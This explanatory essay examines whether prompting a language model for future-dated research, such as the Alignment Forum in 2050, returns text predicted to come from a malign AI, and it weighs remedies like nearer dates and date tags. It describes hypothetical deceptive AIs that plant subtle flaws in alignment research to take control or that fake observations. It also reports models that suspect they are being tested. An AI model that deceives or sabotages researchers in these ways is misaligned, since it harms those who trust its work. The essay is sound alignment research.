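# Keeping AI authors out of the text a language model predicts for a future date

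## Why a future date can bring back text by a predicted AI

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the internet, by having it predict the next token (a word or part of one) and adjusting it so that its predictions improve. One way to understand the result is as a *predictive model*, a system that outputs what it expects an observer of the world to see next, given the text so far. On that understanding, a user who wants research that nobody has written yet could supply a prompt (the text to be continued) containing the title of an article and a date twenty years from now, then read the model's continuation.

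*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) takes as its main example research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. It considers prompting a model to predict what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post their work, in 2050. By then AI systems, some of them hostile, might be writing the forum's posts. A good prediction of the forum would then be a good prediction of what a hostile AI would want its readers to see. The paper grew out of a handful of forum posts from the summer of 2022 that raise the same concern.

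To try to avoid text by a predicted AI, a prompt writer can choose a nearer date, reach a distant date in steps, describe a world that has stopped building AI, ask for evidence of a human author, or ask for less. Each remedy loses some useful output. Nearly all the arguments for and against them are reasoned from first principles, because hardly anyone has run the experiments.

### What a prompt does to a predictive model

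To condition on something, in probability theory, is to take it as given and work out how likely everything else then is. A predictive model conditions on its prompt, and whatever it takes as given is called the *conditional*. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), one of the forum posts, gives the example of a prompt that describes an asteroid about to hit the Earth and ends by introducing an excerpt from the last public broadcast before the impact. A strong predictive model would estimate the most likely ways for such an excerpt to come about, starting from the world as it is. It would allow for how society had changed in the meantime, and for how long before the impact communications would fail. It ranks possible worlds by how likely they are, rather than by how well they fit the prompt. In another example from the post, asking for a lot of paperclips produces a prediction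 of somebody going to a shop to buy them.

The inference runs backwards in time as well as forwards. Hubinger and colleagues give the example that if we learn someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we have strong evidence that the treasure is in the ground today. They call this back inference. The model infers which states of the world most likely produced the text in the prompt, then uses them to predict the text that comes next. The result depends on what the model already knows. Suppose a prompt says that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him may infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model that knows he grew up in the Bay Area needs another explanation and may infer that there was an earthquake, even if the prompt writer only wanted him to be in a different city.

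Hubinger and colleagues told a reader of the paper's forum version that they do not expect a real model to contain an explicit network of causes or a separate back-inference step. They called both "conceptual handles" for thinking about how a predictor might work.

The model produces every word of the output, but in this literature the "author" of a text is whoever's writing the model is predicting, and a prompt can leave that open. In Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), the prompt introduces "Alice", who calls herself the world's best alignment researcher and then answers questions. If her answers are excellent, Alice may be a capable researcher who wants to help, an AI that is playing along until it can act on aims of its own, or an overconfident human who happened to do well on these particular questions. Jermyn points out that adding proofs of 132 theorems under Alice's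 name makes the overconfident human much less likely. The proofs don't help rule out the AI, which could have produced them just as easily. An *AI-authored prediction* is an output whose predicted author is an AI system. The case to avoid is when that author is a *malign AI*, a capable system with harmful aims that writes to manipulate its readers.

A prompt can only supply a language model with observations, so it cannot guarantee that a human wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and co-authors, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A thief can take the diamond and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, so a system that predicts camera frames predicts only what the camera shows, not whether the diamond is there. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process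 that turns events in the world into web pages and web pages into training data. If the prompt includes a news report that all AI research has stopped, it establishes only that such a report exists. The most likely reason may be that the research stopped, but the newspaper may also have got it wrong, or somebody may have planted the story. Hubinger and colleagues call this sort of conditional an *observation conditional*. A label giving the text's web address and date is another example, since someone could fake it or attach it by mistake. No wording can therefore reduce the probability of an AI author to zero.

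All of this assumes that the model is a predictor. Training might instead produce a loose collection of heuristics, or an agent that behaves like a predictor while pursuing something else, and careful wording would not protect against such an agent. Hubinger and colleagues therefore assume, when they analyse prompts, that training has worked and that the model picks each output because it is the best available prediction, without trying to make later predictions easier. Whether today's models fit that description and whether they treat a future date as real are separate disputes. One commenter on Jermyn's post considered the idea of a model that simulates entire worlds to be science fiction. But the danger doesn't require such a detailed simulation. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent distant parts of the world only coarsely, and a coarse guess that an AI wrote the text is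 enough to change what the text contains.

### A distant date and an improbable request

Jermyn's follow-up post, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), describes two ways of getting a malign AI by accident. The first is to ask for text from the distant future. The world 50 years from now has a decent chance of containing a deceptive AI, so a naive request for text from that world could well return text the AI wrote. The second is to ask for something so unlikely that an AI becomes the best explanation for it. Jermyn's example is a prompt in which someone publishes, next year, what appears to be a perfect solution to alignment. A dangerous AI is unlikely to appear within a year, but humans are even less likely to solve alignment in that time, so it becomes more plausible that an AI has taken over and is pretending to have solved it.

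In chess, whether a game was probably played by humans or an AI depends on both its date and its strength. Hubinger and colleagues compare conditioning on "an exceptionally strong chess game" in 1990 and in 2022. In 1990, the most likely source was a pair of exceptional human players. In 2022, if the game is strong enough, an AI almost certainly played it. A request in 2022 for an average game between club players would still most likely produce a game played by humans.

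There is a little evidence that models infer from a text whether an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues had text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, write a short, bland article under the heading "The future of AI" and then complete the phrase "This article was written by". It answered "an AI writer". When they put the phrase before the article instead, it answered "Sophia". One reading is that the model took its own prose as evidence of a machine author. Another is that only machine-written articles tend to end with such a line. The model had also been trained to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI, and the researchers could not reproduce the outputs on a later attempt. The result is therefore anecdotal, and it concerns ordinary machine-written web text, not text by a malign AI. Still, it suggests that models assign some base rate to AI authorship,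 which should rise as AI systems write more of the internet.

A malign AI in a predicted future could affect a present-day reader just by publishing text that manipulates them if a predictive model shows it to them. Jermyn imagines alignment research that looks like very good human work but contains a subtle flaw that lets the AI take control once people build on it. The AI's motive for doing this is less obvious. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, 2022; evhub is Hubinger's forum name) gives the fullest list of possible motives. The AI might suspect that it exists only inside somebody's prediction, or it might follow a decision theory that favors acting for the sake of situations other than the one it seems to be in. Hubinger and colleagues grant that many malign AIs would not care about fooling us, but they argue that it is enough for some to care and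 for the model's predictions to reflect that.

To predict what a malign AI would write, the model needs only the idea that such systems could exist and might do dangerous things, which any human reader of this literature also has. It doesn't have to be especially clever or have seen a malign AI in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues ask us to picture an alignment researcher who tries their best to say exactly what a malign superintelligence would say. Taking that person's advice would be foolish even though they are only human, and a few hundred such people could be a serious threat.

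If malign AIs are unlikely to exist by the date in the prompt, asking for text from that date is fairly safe, but the world would have been fairly safe anyway. If they are likely to exist, asking is dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues therefore conclude that prompting for a future date does not, by itself, lower the overall risk from AI. To help, the prompt must also make malign AIs less likely in the future the model predicts.

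### The AI share

Those odds have a simple form. Call the *AI share* the probability, by the model's own beliefs, that the predicted author is a malign AI, given everything in the prompt. The *horizon*, t, is the number of years between the end of the model's knowledge and the date in the prompt. The following example uses invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic and not as a forecast:

- q = 0.1% is the probability that a malign AI exists already.
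- h = 2% is the probability, in each later year, that one appears if none has so far.
- s is the probability that humans, left to themselves, produce the requested text by year t.
- If a malign AI exists, it always produces the requested text.

For the world to be free of malign AI in year t, none can exist at the start and none can appear in any of the t years. The probability of that is (1 − q)(1 − h)^t, so the probability that one does exist is

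A(t) = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)^t.

The requested text can now turn up in two ways. Either a malign AI exists and writes it, with probability A, or no such AI exists and humans write it, with probability (1 − A)s. The AI share is the first as a fraction of the total:

AI share = A / (A + (1 − A)s).

The easiest request is for whatever is on the forum that day. Humans are sure to have posted something, so s = 1. With a horizon of 20 years, 0.98 to the power of 20 is about 0.668, and multiplying by 0.999 gives 0.667, so A is 0.333. The share of answers that come from a malign AI is therefore 33%, solely because of the date. If the prompt instead asks for a result that humans have only a 10% chance of reaching in those 20 years, the share rises to 83%.

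The example is crude and tends to overstate the chance of an AI author. Humans might still post on the forum in a world with a malign AI, but the formula attributes all of their posts to the AI. It also assumes that h is constant and that a malign AI, once it appears, is there for good. The form of the result does not depend on these details, and it is easier to see in terms of odds. The odds of an AI author against a human one are A/(1 − A) multiplied by 1/s. james.lucassen and evhub derive the second factor from Bayes' rule. A condition that would come about naturally with probability x is certain if an AI is arranging events, so observing it multiplies the odds of an AI by 1/x. Halving the chance that humans would have done it therefore doubles the odds of an AI. They treat the first factor separately, as the risk that an AI appears during the predicted history. They suggest that ten years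 of predicted history might be fine, but a thousand probably would not be.

### The floor

With the horizon set to zero, the yearly risk h drops out of the formula and only q remains. The model still assigns some probability to a malign AI existing now, and nothing the prompt says about the future can reduce that probability to zero. This is the *floor*, which is a tenth of a percent in the example. Hubinger and colleagues think the real figure could be quite high by the time anyone has a predictive model powerful enough to be worth using this way, if only because nobody outside an AI company knows for sure what is running inside it.

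Even a 0.1% chance that an AI already exists matters, because that AI would be present from the first day of whatever future the prompt describes. If it is capable enough, it can fake any later observation in that future, including news reports and signed endorsements. Each observation added to the prompt therefore makes the human explanation a little less likely and leaves the AI explanation as likely as before. When humans would meet a request with probability less than q, the model mostly returns the AI's text. In the example, with t = 0, the AI share is 50% for a request that humans would meet with probability 0.1%, and 91% if that probability is 0.01%.

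This matters most for the remedies, which are themselves observations that a prompt writer adds. A prompt that reports a worldwide halt to AI research may well lower h, but the halt is also unlikely, and its probability enters the same calculation as that of the research result. The calculation uses the model's probabilities, which can differ from the writer's. A writer might think an event fairly likely when the model, which may represent world politics more accurately, assigns it a probability far below the floor. For real future dates, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for its probability first. They expect this to be much harder for a *counterfactual present*, an imagined version of today in which the prompt's claims hold.

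They offer only one direct way to lower the minimum probability that an AI wrote the predicted text, and it changes the training data rather than just the prompt. They would train the model only on older data, from a time when a hidden AI was less plausible, and ask it for no text dated after the present. This leaves less training data and rules out predicting future text, which was the goal.

### How much an AI could really fake

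The last few paragraphs assume, as james.lucassen and evhub openly do, that the AI can anticipate which conditions a prompt writer will choose in worlds where it does not exist, and can arrange events to meet them with probability of about 1. Commenting under their post, Jermyn was struck by how much depends on this assumption. Let f be the probability that an existing AI brings about the particular observations in the prompt. The odds of an AI author are then multiplied by f/s instead of 1/s, so if f is smaller than s, the observations count *against* an AI. In the running example at t = 0 and s = 0.1%, cutting f from 100% to 10% lowers the AI share from 50% to 9%.

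Hubinger and colleagues accept the point, writing that it is "clearly not fully true" that malign AIs would know exactly what the prompt will contain and could always fake it. To the extent that this assumption is false, the prompt writer benefits. The argument for a floor still holds, but the floor is lower, at roughly q times f. Nobody has tried to estimate how much lower.

Jermyn proposed that a prompt writer could lower f by choosing the conditional at random. If the writer picks one of ten different conditionals that would all serve the purpose, an AI that has to guess will be right at most a tenth of the time. Lucassen replied with a toy example suggesting that randomising is equivalent to asking for something less specific. Suppose there are four helpful events, each with a natural probability of 1/8. They must be mutually exclusive, since otherwise the AI could bring about all of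 them and would not need to guess. If the writer picks one at random, a guessing AI matches it with probability 1/4, while it happens naturally with probability 1/8, so the odds of an AI double. But the event "one of these four happens" has a natural probability of 1/2, and conditioning on that would also double the odds. Jermyn accepted this. Lucassen wanted a proper proof before giving up on the idea, but neither the post nor the comments contain one.

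f depends on an AI's motive as well as its ability. A commenter on Jermyn's first post worried that a prompt describing a very unlikely world would return one where an AI had taken over and was putting the world through "weird dances" to attract the attention of someone running a predictor. Jermyn asked why that would be more likely than humans happening to do the weird thing on their own. The commenter's general point was that if a future is very unlikely to follow from our own, presumably safe, present, more of its probability will tend to come from other pasts. That point is sound, but it doesn't show that those other pasts contain an AI that would bother to stage such a future. This seems to be the weakest part of the argument for the floor. Some floor surely exists, since q is not zero and some AIs could fake some things, but prompt writers can't tell how close they are to it because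 they don't have values for q and f.

### Two measures of useful output

A remedy can make the output safe by making it worthless, so each remedy must also be judged by how useful the remaining output is. The first measure is how many years of *serial research* the prompt obtains, meaning research in which each result builds on the one before. Serial research takes time, and adding workers cannot fully replace that time. Jermyn thinks this could decide whether the approach is useful for alignment. Many short predictions made in parallel may be enough if alignment splits into separate problems. But if each idea depends on earlier ones, alignment will require long predictions, which are the ones where malign AIs appear.

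The second measure is the level of skill the predicted authors reach. Hubinger and colleagues set an upper limit on it called the *max-human level*, which is whatever any group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time (they suggest about five years). They hope that the first AI systems able to transform the world will have abilities below that limit, so that those abilities can be elicited by having a model predict humans.

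Years and skill are separate measures. Twenty years of posts by ordinary researchers scores high on years and only moderately on skill, and a brilliant paper dated next month does the reverse. In the formula, more years increase A and more skill reduces s. Above the max-human level, s is practically zero, so the predicted author is an AI whatever the prompt's date.

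## Checking that the model takes the date as real

The AI share depends on the horizon, and the horizon that matters is the one the model works with. Writing "2050" at the top of a prompt does not guarantee a prediction of 2050, and if the model ignores the date, choosing a nearer one changes nothing. A model can read a future-dated prompt in three ways:

- as a real document from that date
- as a present-day document that pretends to come from the future, such as a short story, a forecast or a hoax
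- as a prompt that somebody made up to get an answer out of a language model.

The model predicts future research only on the first reading. On the second, it predicts what someone today would write under a future date. On the third, Hubinger and colleagues worry that it will predict what the user would have typed next in a longer prompt, or treat the text as part of a database of prompts.

A model may not treat a future date as real. It has never been trained on a document written after its training data ended, so it may assign a higher probability to somebody having written the text now than to a text from the future having got into the data. But its data covers many years and doesn't establish exactly when collection stopped. Developers also train existing models further on newer text, so a model trained on text up to 2021 might reasonably predict documents from 2022. This makes a date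 a year or two away more plausible, but the effect is much weaker for 2050.

Models are often wrong about when their own knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists the cutoff dates that models give for themselves next to the dates their developers give. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, while Anthropic gives August 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, while Anthropic gives January 2025. If the models also use those earlier dates when they predict text, they are predicting further ahead than the prompt writer thinks.

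### The 2022 tests

When Hubinger and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to write from a future date, it tended to use "today" to mean the actual present. They also showed text-davinci-002 excerpts from newspaper articles under various dates and asked whether each was authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted under an earlier date, even when nothing else in the text indicated the year. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article again when dated 2100. It also accepted a story about Democrats doing well in the midterms when the story was dated to odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and a story about snow in New York when it was dated July.

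If a model fails to detect that snow in July is unusual, its assessments of text dated 2050 are unreliable. The researchers say only that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction.

The tests also led the researchers to drop one of their own examples. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", text-davinci-003 wrote an essay explaining that there is no single solution. An earlier version of the paper added a future date to get a more serious attempt. The tests convinced the researchers that the date's effect "wasn't clearly real", so they put "ARC Technical Report" in the title instead (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded). The model then at least claimed to present a full solution. The published example therefore relies on naming a source, and the paper has no comparable example that uses a date.

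### What newer models do with dates

Some of the 2022 failures look out of date. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked models to sort events from their training data into chronological order. GPT-5 made no mistakes at medium or high reasoning effort, however long the list was. At lower effort it did worse on longer lists, as earlier models had. But sorting these events is a different task from treating a date as real when no training document carries it.

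*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test. The researchers gave models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present or future one. The year in which the past tense stops being more probable is the year the model implicitly treats as the present. Across 13 models with no training beyond the initial text prediction, that year fell on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. So models separate past from future fairly sharply.

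The researchers then tried to move that year by telling models "The current year is" followed by a target between 1900 and 2250. A small model they had trained to use such statements gave the right year 94.6% of the time when asked, but the year implied by its verbs matched the target only 1.7% of the time and stayed between 2019 and 2030. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the newer models they tried, gave the right year every time, but its verbs matched the target only 53.3% of the time. For every other model, the verbs matched less than 40% of the time.

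A model can therefore answer that the year is 2050 and still write as though 2050 were in the future, which resembles GPT-3.5's use of "today". So asking a model for the year doesn't test whether it takes the date as real. A full document with a date, an address and plausible surroundings might work better than a one-line statement. These models are also much smaller than the largest ones in use.

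Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, has sometimes failed to accept the current date or recent events as real. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking it to edit nonfiction about recent events. In its visible reasoning, it treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario", partly because the date it had been given, November 18, 2025, seemed to lie in the future. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* collects similar reasoning about real news from 2026. In one passage Gemini treats the news as satire or an alternate reality, in another it takes the question as a request for a forecast, and in a third it concludes that it is being tested. These are the second and third readings, applied to real documents. Users picked out the examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, and Gemini still nearly always reached a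 reasonable answer.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause of Gemini's confusion about dates, using 800 prompts that ask it to summarise documents dated 2026. They took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through initial training and trained it on example replies to 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo, an openly published model. The confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the replies and disappeared when the replies came from Olmo's data. Using Gemini's replies only for prompts that mention dates was enough to produce the confusion. Removing those prompts while keeping Gemini's other replies had almost no effect on it.

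So a chat model may reject a future date largely because of how its developer trained it to answer, and only partly because of what it predicts about the world. That makes the problem somewhat easier to fix, since different training stops the model from rejecting the date. But training a model to accept a date doesn't by itself make it predict the future.

### When the prompt looks like a prompt

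Telling the model that everything is real probably won't rule out the third reading. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told they were dealing with real users still put the probability of an evaluation at 15% to 55%. Without that statement, the figure was about as high or higher. Asking a model whether it is being tested may encourage the suspicion, and suspecting a test is not quite the same as predicting a longer prompt. Still, the way a request is worded seems to matter more than a statement in it that the request is real.

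Hubinger and colleagues consider training a second model to tell real text from prompts, then using only the prompts that it classifies as real. Researchers who audit AI agents already do something similar. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a judge model is given one invented transcript and one real one, in varying order, and picks which it rates as real. The "realism win rate" is the share of comparisons in which it picks the invented transcript. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from real sessions and checks whether the invented continuation scores worse than the session it continues. A prompt writer could compare a real forum page with its future-dated copy in the same way.

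The filter only works if the judge is as good at spotting fakes as the model that will receive the prompt. Some flaws in a fake are also much easier to spot than to avoid. Nobody knows the prime factors of the very large number RSA-2048, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying it out. A real document from 2050 might contain many such facts, and the writer of a fake would have to leave them all out without making the gaps suspicious.

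Hubinger and colleagues therefore doubt that a prompt writer can hide the prompt from a capable model. They would prefer a model that recognises a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the prompt's contents were real. They say it is uncertain whether training produces this behaviour. But AI companies have a commercial reason to learn how to produce it, since a model that continues its users' questions instead of answering them is useless.

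### Training on text in time order

Developers usually train language models on text in no particular order, so a model can learn about 2020 before it predicts an article from 2010. Hubinger and colleagues suggest sorting the text by date. The model would first learn from the oldest documents, then predict slightly newer ones, and so on up to the present. Predicting next month's text would then be the same task the model did throughout training.

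The weakness is that the model gets little practice at predicting far ahead. If the text arrives continuously, nearly every example requires predicting only a very short time ahead, and if the developer leaves gaps of several years, there are only a few gaps to learn from. Hubinger and colleagues think a model that robustly predicts a minute ahead could be improved step by step until it predicts much further, but they don't expect it to start predicting that far ahead by itself.

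Economists have built similar models for a different purpose, to stop a model from "forecasting" share prices it has already read about. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series called ChronoGPT, made by continuing to train earlier models on newer text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tests the series on American presidential elections to check that no later facts had leaked into the data, so wrong answers were the desired result. The version with data up to 1999 got none of the five later elections right, and named Clinton for 2000, 2008 and 2016. With five questions and models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the test is weak evidence about whether a large model could learn to forecast this way. But training in time order can evidently keep later facts out of a model without teaching it to predict them.

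Dividing the training data by period doesn't solve this problem. *TiMoE* (2025) trains six separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and, for each document, combines only the models trained on text up to that document's date. A document dated 2050 would get the same six models as one dated 2024.

### Tagging text with its date and address

Hubinger and colleagues' other proposal is to tag every training document with its true date and web address. Each tag would list the two in random order between special opening and closing markers, and tags would appear at random points in the text. The model would learn how documents with a given tag tend to read. The prompt writer would then supply a tag with the Alignment Forum's address and a future date, which should make a real post more likely than a present-day imitation on some other site. Since tags can appear anywhere, the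 writer could also insert just the opening marker partway through a text and see which date and address the model fills in. That would show directly whether the model is treating the text as a real future post or an imitation, and might also hint at which author it is predicting.

Developers already train models on tagged text, but the tags seldom include dates. According to *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), Dhingra and colleagues added timestamps to a fill-in-the-blank training task in 2022. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model whose training documents begin with tags for content type, language, domain and source, but it lists no date tag. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts a web address before each document for the first 90% of training and omits it for the rest, because models that have only seen tagged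 text do worse without tags.

That study also excludes the tags from what the model learns to predict, since including them slightly hurt performance. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) does the same with tags between special markers, similar to the format Hubinger and colleagues propose. This setup speeds up ordinary training, but the model is never trained to fill in a tag, so a prompt writer could not use its predicted tags to check its beliefs. *Step 3.5 Flash* does train on the tags at first, which shows that a developer can keep the model's ability to predict them.

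Finding out when text was written is a practical problem for both proposals. *DatedGPT* (2026), which trains a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2024, sorts web pages by when a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s. Crawl dates are good enough for keeping later text out, but a model trained with them as tags would learn that text labeled 2015 is often much older. A 2050 label would then be weaker evidence to the model that a text was written in 2050.

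Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit, as visibly as possible, to using only genuine tags in training. They think a false tag in a prompt should then do no harm, provided the model has learned to predict only the process that collects its training data. If it has learned to predict any similar-looking stream of text, false tags in prompts are also evidence that tags are unreliable. Even if every training tag is correct, no training document carries a future date, so the model must still extrapolate from the dates in its training data.

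### Staying in the present

A prompt writer can instead ask for text from a counterfactual present, where no AI built in later years can be the author. Hubinger and colleagues are agnostic about whether this is safer or more useful than predicting the future.

The drawback is that the model can only predict what could plausibly happen now. If nobody alive could do the work, the most likely document with the right title is a parody. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of an April Fools' post as easily as a serious one. To make a parody less likely, the prompt writer can add that the book was still online a week later and that specialists had reviewed it in detail. But a breakthrough today is already unlikely enough to suggest that an AI secretly wrote the book, and each added detail makes that explanation more likely.

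In the running example, a horizon of 20 years raises the probability that a malign AI exists from about 0.001 to 0.5, or roughly 500 times. Staying in the present is therefore safer unless those 20 years would make humans more than 500 times as likely to produce the text. For the result that humans have a 10% chance of reaching in 20 years, the AI share was 83%. If they had a 1% chance of having it today, the share in the counterfactual present would be only 9%. The advantage disappears once today's chance falls to 0.02%. Today's chance might be well above that for a solid next step in an existing line of work, but probably not for a full solution to alignment.

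Hubinger and colleagues note that the model might infer that alignment research is already further along, rather than that an AI is behind the breakthrough. This would make the problem less severe by limiting how strange the model's predictions get. A developer could encourage this inference by removing whatever makes the breakthrough implausible from the training data, as long as the model doesn't learn to predict the filtering instead.

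### A check to run

The easiest way to find out how a model treats future dates is to test it with dates that fall after its training text ends but have already passed. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists 26 versions of ChronoGPT, with training text that ends in each year from 1999 to 2024, and 12 versions of DatedGPT for 2013 to 2024. These models are small, so the check is worth repeating on a larger open model with a documented cutoff, if possible using a version from before its developer trained it to chat.

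1. Collect about a hundred news articles from one outlet that appeared after the model's data ends, and a hundred from before. Remove any dates from the text.
2. Put some seasonal stories under the right month and then the wrong one, and measure how probable the model finds the text each time. If snow is as probable in a New York July as in January, the model isn't using the date and there is no point in going on.
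3. Measure the probability of each later article under its true date, under the last date in the training data, and under its true date with a line calling it a short story. If the model takes the date as real, the true date alone should give the highest figure.
4. After each article, have the model choose between a genuine article, a piece of fiction or forecasting, and a prompt written for an AI. Change the order of the options from one article to the next. Compare the later articles with the earlier ones, since some models call genuine text fake whatever its date.
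5. Repeat the fourth step with the same articles dated five, ten and thirty years ahead, to see how far the model's acceptance extends.

The tense test can usefully supplement the third and fourth steps but not replace them. A story set in 2050 could also contain "In 2040 there was", so the right tense shows only that the date has affected the model's output. If the model labels the later articles fiction much more often than the earlier ones, the prompt writer is probably getting the counterfactual present whatever the prompt's date, and should judge each request by how likely humans are to have fulfilled it today.

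## Choosing a near date instead of a distant one

If a model takes the date in a prompt as real, a nearer date leaves less time for a malign AI to appear. In his 2022 follow-up post, Jermyn proposes asking the model for a copy of the Alignment Forum as it will be five years in the future. The prompt needs little more than a web address and a date. If it works, researchers can read work that would otherwise have taken their field five years to write. Jermyn accepts a small chance that a misaligned AI wrote some of it, and suggests a shorter period for anyone who finds that chance too high.

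The proposal is cautious because Jermyn had stopped assuming a perfect model. In his first post, he imagined researchers working for thousands of years in a world that bans machine learning, but a real model might be bad at predicting a world so unlike ours. It might still describe airplanes in a world where the industrial revolution never happened, because its training data is full of them. The follow-up therefore allows only prompts about events after the training data ends.

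Jermyn adds two variants. In the first, the prompt describes researchers as having spent more time on the problems the prompt writer considers most important. In the second, the model predicts what researchers five years from now will wish they had done instead. Readers might disagree with the answer, but Jermyn thinks they would still learn the pitfalls of a line of research without anyone having to pursue it.

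He considers all of these mild conditionals, meaning humans would quite probably meet them anyway. Asking for the forum's ordinary posts adds no risk beyond that of the date itself. The same is true of the second variant, because researchers often write about their regrets.

It is less clear that steering the researchers is a mild intervention. Suppose that, in the running example, they have an even chance of making the desired shift in attention without any help. If an AI would always bring about the shift, the AI share for posts five years ahead rises from 10% to 18%. If an AI is no more likely than humans to bring it about, the share stays at 10%. Steering therefore adds little to the AI share when the field might well make the shift by itself, or when an AI would have no reason to arrange it.

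### When a short deadline makes things worse

A nearer date also leaves humans less time to do the work. Hubinger and colleagues point out that for a very hard request, such as Jermyn's example of a perfect solution to alignment within a year, choosing a nearer date can therefore raise the AI share overall.

The running example shows both effects. It assumes a 0.1% chance that a malign AI already exists and 2% for each later year. The chances of humans fully solving alignment are again invented.

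| Horizon | AI share for ordinary posts | Chance that humans find a full solution | AI share for a full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 0.01% | 99.5% |
| 5 years | 10% | 1% | 91% |
| 20 years | 33% | 20% | 71% |
| 50 years | 64% | 50% | 78% |

A nearer date is always safer for ordinary posts, but for a full solution, one year is the worst of the four horizons and 20 years is the best. Even at 20 years, the AI-written share is 71%, which is far too high to trust the result. The share is rising again by 50 years because the extra 30 years increase the chance of an AI solution more than the chance of a human one.

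The odds of an AI author are A/(1 − A) divided by s. Moving the date from 20 years away to five reduces A/(1 − A) from 0.50 to 0.11, or nearly fivefold, so it makes the output safer if it reduces the humans' chance of success by a smaller factor. The nearer date is safer for a clear summary of existing results, since humans are about as likely to write one in five years as in 20. It is less safe for a full solution, since the humans' chance of producing one falls twentyfold.

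A/(1 − A) is also the value of s at which an AI and a human are equally likely to be the author. In the example it is 2% at one year, 11% at five and 50% at 20. At 50 years no such value exists, because even an ordinary post is more likely to be by an AI than by a human. Hubinger and colleagues likewise remark that the further ahead the model predicts, the less improbable a request has to be before a deceptive AI becomes the best explanation. Because the value at one year is only 2%, a result with a one-in-twenty chance would still probably have a human author if the prompt is dated next year. But very few impressive results have even that much chance of appearing within a year.

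So a prompt writer who chooses a nearer date usually has to ask for less as well. How strongly this applies to a given hard problem depends on probabilities that nobody knows. If humans had a 1% chance of solving alignment within a year, instead of 0.01%, the AI share at one year would be 68%, slightly better than at 20 years.

### The research that a near date gives up

A prompt dated five years ahead can return at most five years of serial research. Hubinger and colleagues think limiting the timespan makes the approach much less competitive, meaning it would compare badly with what other people could get from equally capable AI. In the running example, moving from 20 years to five gives up 15 years of research to cut the AI share for ordinary posts from 33% to 10%.

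Over the first few years, the AI share rises by roughly two percentage points a year without a sudden jump, so the arithmetic doesn't give a best date. The prompt writer has to decide how large a share to tolerate, which determines how distant the date can be. Repeating short predictions, or running many at once, might recover some of the lost research, but both carry their own risks.

The horizon might have to be very short. When strong predictive models exist and human-level AI is imminent, Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting only a few days to a week ahead, and they call even this quite risky. A week of alignment research is worth little, so they would use such predictions to work out which arguments might persuade other developers to slow down or join forces.

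They also note that weaker models can predict further ahead more safely, because they are built earlier and so are further in time from any malign AI. This is awkward for the whole approach, because the models that can most safely predict 20 years of research are the least able to do it well.

### How soon the model expects dangerous AI

Jermyn's five years, counted from 2022, end in 2027, when some forecasters now expect AI systems to take over AI research. Two forecasts from 2026 give very different real-world values for the 2% in the running example.

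The slower one comes from a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the experts give a 25% chance that AGI comes by 2039 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039, or a little under 2% a year.

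The faster one comes from a group that publishes regular forecasts of AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that they all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If "likely" means at least an even chance by the end of 2027, and that chance is spread evenly over the months until then, the rate is about 5% a month.

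If every such system would be malign and the prompt writer tolerates an AI share of 10% for ordinary posts, the experts' forecast allows a horizon of about six years and the other forecast about two months. Assuming that every system would be malign is much too pessimistic, but if only a tenth were, both horizons would be about ten times longer and the ratio between them would stay the same.

Some of the gap comes from the two groups forecasting different things. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A malign AI could write deceptive research long before it met that standard, so six years is probably too long. The faster forecast may be too short, because a Superhuman AI Researcher might not be malign and because the forecast leaves out a deliberate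 slowdown, which a model predicting the real world would account for.

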